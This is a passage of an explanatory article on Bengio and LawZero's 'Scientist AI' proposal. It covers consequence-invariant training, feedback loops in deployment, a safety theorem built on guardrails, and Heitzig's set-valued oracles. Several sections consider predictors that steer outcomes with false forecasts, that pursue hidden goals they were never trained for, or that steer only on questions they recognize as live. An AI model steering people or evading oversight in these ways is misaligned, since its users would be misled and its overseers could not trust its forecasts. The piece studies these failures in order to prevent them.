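| Practice | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between saved versions by their accuracy on old repair records | Yes | The forecasts can't change the records |
| Updating the predictor each spring on the result of the repair it influenced | No | Its own forecasts help determine its updates |
| Adding those results to a larger dataset and starting a new run | Yes | They count as ordinary observations |
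| Trying two versions on live customers and keeping the more accurate one | No | Deployment results select the predictor |
| Rewarding forecasts that customers say they like | No | The reward depends on how people react |
| Passing gradients through a model of the owner's choice | No | The updates use predicted consequences |

The ban on yearly updates is stricter than necessary to prevent steering, since updates that treat the decision as given don't reward steering. The ban on live trials is essential, because a predictor that was pessimistic about overhauls would win those trials.

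A new training run can easily become part of a feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains a new predictor every year on all the repair records so far. If last year's version was pessimistic about overhauls, the new records contain mostly failed patches, but training doesn't reward any predictor for causing this. If the developer then compares the two versions' live accuracy and goes back to the old one when the new one does worse, the developer is again selecting predictors by their results in deployment. The definition also covers only the developer's own process, so owners who choose whichever predictor has the best record could still fill the market with pessimistic ones.

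Ordinary language models learn to imitate people, including people who are trying to persuade or deceive. LawZero would instead label each piece of text in the training data as something that a particular source said. If a consultant claimed that overhauls never work, the dataset would record that he said so, and the predictor would have to estimate whether it was true. LawZero would enter only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements as facts.

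### A symmetry between possible futures

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the definition. It considers swaps between futures that the initial assumptions treat as equally likely, with the past left unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if these swaps don't change its answers. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. They require invariance only of the training process and its objective, because a partly trained predictor will make errors that are not symmetric under the swaps.

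In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, but is limited to between 25 and 75 percent. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor could steer the marker toward position 10 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25 percent whenever it was to the right. Swapping left and right would make this predictor steer the marker toward −10 instead, so it isn't consequence-invariant.

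However, the left-right symmetry doesn't exclude a preference for predictable outcomes. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a predictor that pushes the marker toward zero passes this test, since zero is its own mirror image. A predictor that gives a 75 percent chance to a move away from zero whenever the marker isn't at zero also passes. Its 75 percent forecasts come true, and each has an expected quadratic score of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 50 percent.

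It also does little to protect the factory owner. Success is much more likely after an overhaul than after a patch, so swapping the two repairs would not give an equally likely future. The training target and the ban on feedback protect her instead.

### The safety theorem

Even if the posterior is a safe target, training might produce a dangerous predictor before reaching it. The theorem limits the probability of this.

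Designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of that event, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55 percent chance that they would, but estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

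A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount. The posterior supplies the odds for this definition. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in a band have nearly the same training loss.
2. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
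3. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within any band.
4. At any point in training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is then at most *C* × *R*. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*.

For example, if dangerous predictors make up at most one in a billion of every band, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces one is at most one in a million. The theorem assumes that *C* is finite and that training never reaches predictors that the random starting distribution excludes. It doesn't settle the important question of whether *C* and *R* are small.

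The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves, random play succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the 2026 paper's example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause widespread harm. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

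But the errors may not be independent, and the theorem doesn't assume that they are. A predictor that understated every risk would make all 10,000 errors because of a single flaw. A habit of steering toward predictable outcomes could likewise produce many false forecasts at once. The paper acknowledges that its estimate of *R* can fail if harmful errors coincide with the ways networks vary most easily.

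The argument that *C* is small relies on consequence-invariant training, in which no update depends on what a predictor causes. Such training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they shared some feature that lowers the loss. Nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R*. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

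The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt the claim about *C*. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, so it should become safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. That is also an assumption, because many releases that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents built on top of the predictor. It also measures danger as an expectation under the posterior, so it misses hazards that the data don't reveal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions. The most important gap for the owner is that one false forecast is enough to steer her, while the argument for a small *R* concerns harms that require many errors or very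 large ones.

### Letting audited code choose the answer

Some questions have several self-consistent answers, such as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 in the earlier bank example. If the predictor itself chose one, its choice would determine how likely the bank was to survive.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias by asking the predictor only hypothetical questions, such as how likely a run would be if it answered 0.1. Each question has a single answer, and training rewards the predictor only for getting it right. They say ensuring accurate answers is still an open problem.

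Separate code then selects which forecast to publish. Bengio and colleagues require this code to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, and those criteria may include consequences. For instance, the code could publish the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which for the bank would be 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the least committal forecast. If that means the one closest to 50 percent, the code would publish 0.6.

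When no forecast is self-consistent, the code can choose the one with the smallest discrepancy. The owner's original question had no self-consistent forecast, because she would order an overhaul if the forecast was below 0.5 and patch the machine otherwise. A forecast just below 0.5 would miss the resulting probability of 0.75 by about 0.25, while any forecast of 0.5 or more would miss by at least 0.45. The code would therefore publish a number just below 0.5. This would lead her to the better repair, but only by luck, because her interests aren't part of the criterion.

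### Heitzig's range of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual oracles, which predict what would happen if nobody read their answers, because anyone who reads such an answer knows that its premise is false. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to affect what they do, so Heitzig would accept that effect. Heitzig also objects to leaving a choice between self-consistent answers, because a capable system might learn to influence the choice. To remove the choice, Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities that a fixed rule determines.

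In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. An encouraging answer makes everyone work harder and brings in more money. If the answer is a range, she reacts to its midpoint, but the uncertainty moves her chance of success back toward 0.40, which is what it would be with no answer. The table gives the results of Heitzig's formulas.

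| Announced chance of success | Actual chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |

The single forecasts 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 are all self-consistent. Heitzig sets a stricter standard for a set of forecasts. Whether the founder acts on any part of the set or ignores it, the resulting chance of success must be in the set. The set must also contain only probabilities that one of these responses would produce. Several sets may meet this standard, and the oracle reports the smallest. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that a smallest one exists.

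The oracle can construct the answer step by step. Disregarding the answer leads to 0.40, so 0.40 must be in the set. Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31, announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and further steps give 0.17, 0.14 and eventually 0.10. If the oracle may report only unbroken intervals, it reports 0.10 to 0.40. Without that restriction, Heitzig's computation gives everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points up to 0.40, a set that would be awkward to report.

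Heitzig proves that intervals often run from the probability if the predictor gives no answer to the self-consistent forecast that someone would reach by asking repeatedly. The proof assumes that a more optimistic forecast never lowers the resulting probability, and that a range never leads to a probability outside those that its individual values would produce. The startup example breaks the assumption about ranges, but its smallest interval still has this form.

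This answer leaves out 0.80 and 0.90, although both would come true if announced. Heitzig therefore offers a variant in which the answer must include every self-consistent forecast, which gives a range of 0.10 to 0.90. Each rule fully determines the oracle's answer, but the designer must pick the rule, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. The founder's chance of success is 22 percent after the narrower answer and 41 percent after the wider one, while a forecast of 0.90 would have given her a 90 percent chance.

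The smallest interval can also change abruptly. The formulas would give an interval from 0.10 to 0.78 if her chance with no answer were 0.78, but from 0.82 to 0.90 if it were 0.82. A small error in estimating that chance could therefore turn a mostly discouraging answer into a very encouraging one.

If the oracle's report doesn't affect the outcome, the set shrinks to a single probability. The factory owner would then get 0.75 for an overhaul and 0.05 for a patch, as long as the network behind the oracle estimated them without bias. Heitzig would train that network for accuracy and let a separate search find the set, without passing any training signal back through the search. But only the report the oracle actually makes can be checked against an outcome, much as the owner never sees the outcome of the repair she rejects. Heitzig lists estimating the effects of the other possible reports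 as an open question.

### Could a goal arise anyway?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as an AI agent and that the method falls short in theory and practice. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2025 proposal tried to limit self-modelling, for instance by leaving references to the AI out of its questions. The 2026 version requires the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, and relies on training that never rewards it for those effects.

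Bengio and colleagues consider a harder case, in which training produces a network with a goal it was never rewarded for pursuing. They argue that such a network could do serious harm only by making coordinated false forecasts, which the loss penalizes and which few networks would produce. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes coordination harder.

This reply is less convincing for a predictor that seeks a high score than for one that seeks power. On old records, a score-seeker and an honest predictor would get the same loss. A score-seeker that could recognize live questions might steer only on those, and no later update in that run would correct it. The proposal requires training to include many questions about the effects of releasing answers, which should make live questions harder to recognize. Consequence-invariant training also does not reinforce steering,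 so the habit would have to come from somewhere else.

A predictor could inherit such habits if its training starts from an existing language model that has them. Bengio and colleagues therefore specify that it should not start from one, though they suggest experiments that do, to test parts of the design.

When asked in 2025 which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the statements that the predictor evaluates. Nobody directly observes whether most claims are true, so the predictor might use "the overhaul will succeed" to mean something slightly different from what people mean by it. Bengio has arguments that this won't happen but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the predictor's understanding of such statements with an ordinary language model's.

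### Could it keep up?

In an April 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Bengio said that his approach requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. He also claimed that the result might be more capable than current models. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, doubted this because, if it were true, companies would be investing more in the approach. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods.

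Critics also fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while training a model at the scale of the leading companies' systems would cost billions. Bengio acknowledged that success was not guaranteed, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify trying several approaches. A predictor could be useful before it matched the best agents, by estimating the harm their proposed actions would cause and blocking the dangerous ones.

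People want AI systems that act, but a pure predictor only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the code around the predictor can search databases, run programs and call other tools while the predictor itself stays neutral. They rule out training the predictor through its own interactions with the world, because this would bring back the feedback that the design excludes. Developers of competing agents can still train their systems this way.

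Bengio is also working on a version that acts. Code would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, then use those estimates to choose an action. If the code always took the action with the best forecast, it would be following the max rule, and there would be no outcomes against which to check the forecasts for the actions it rejected.
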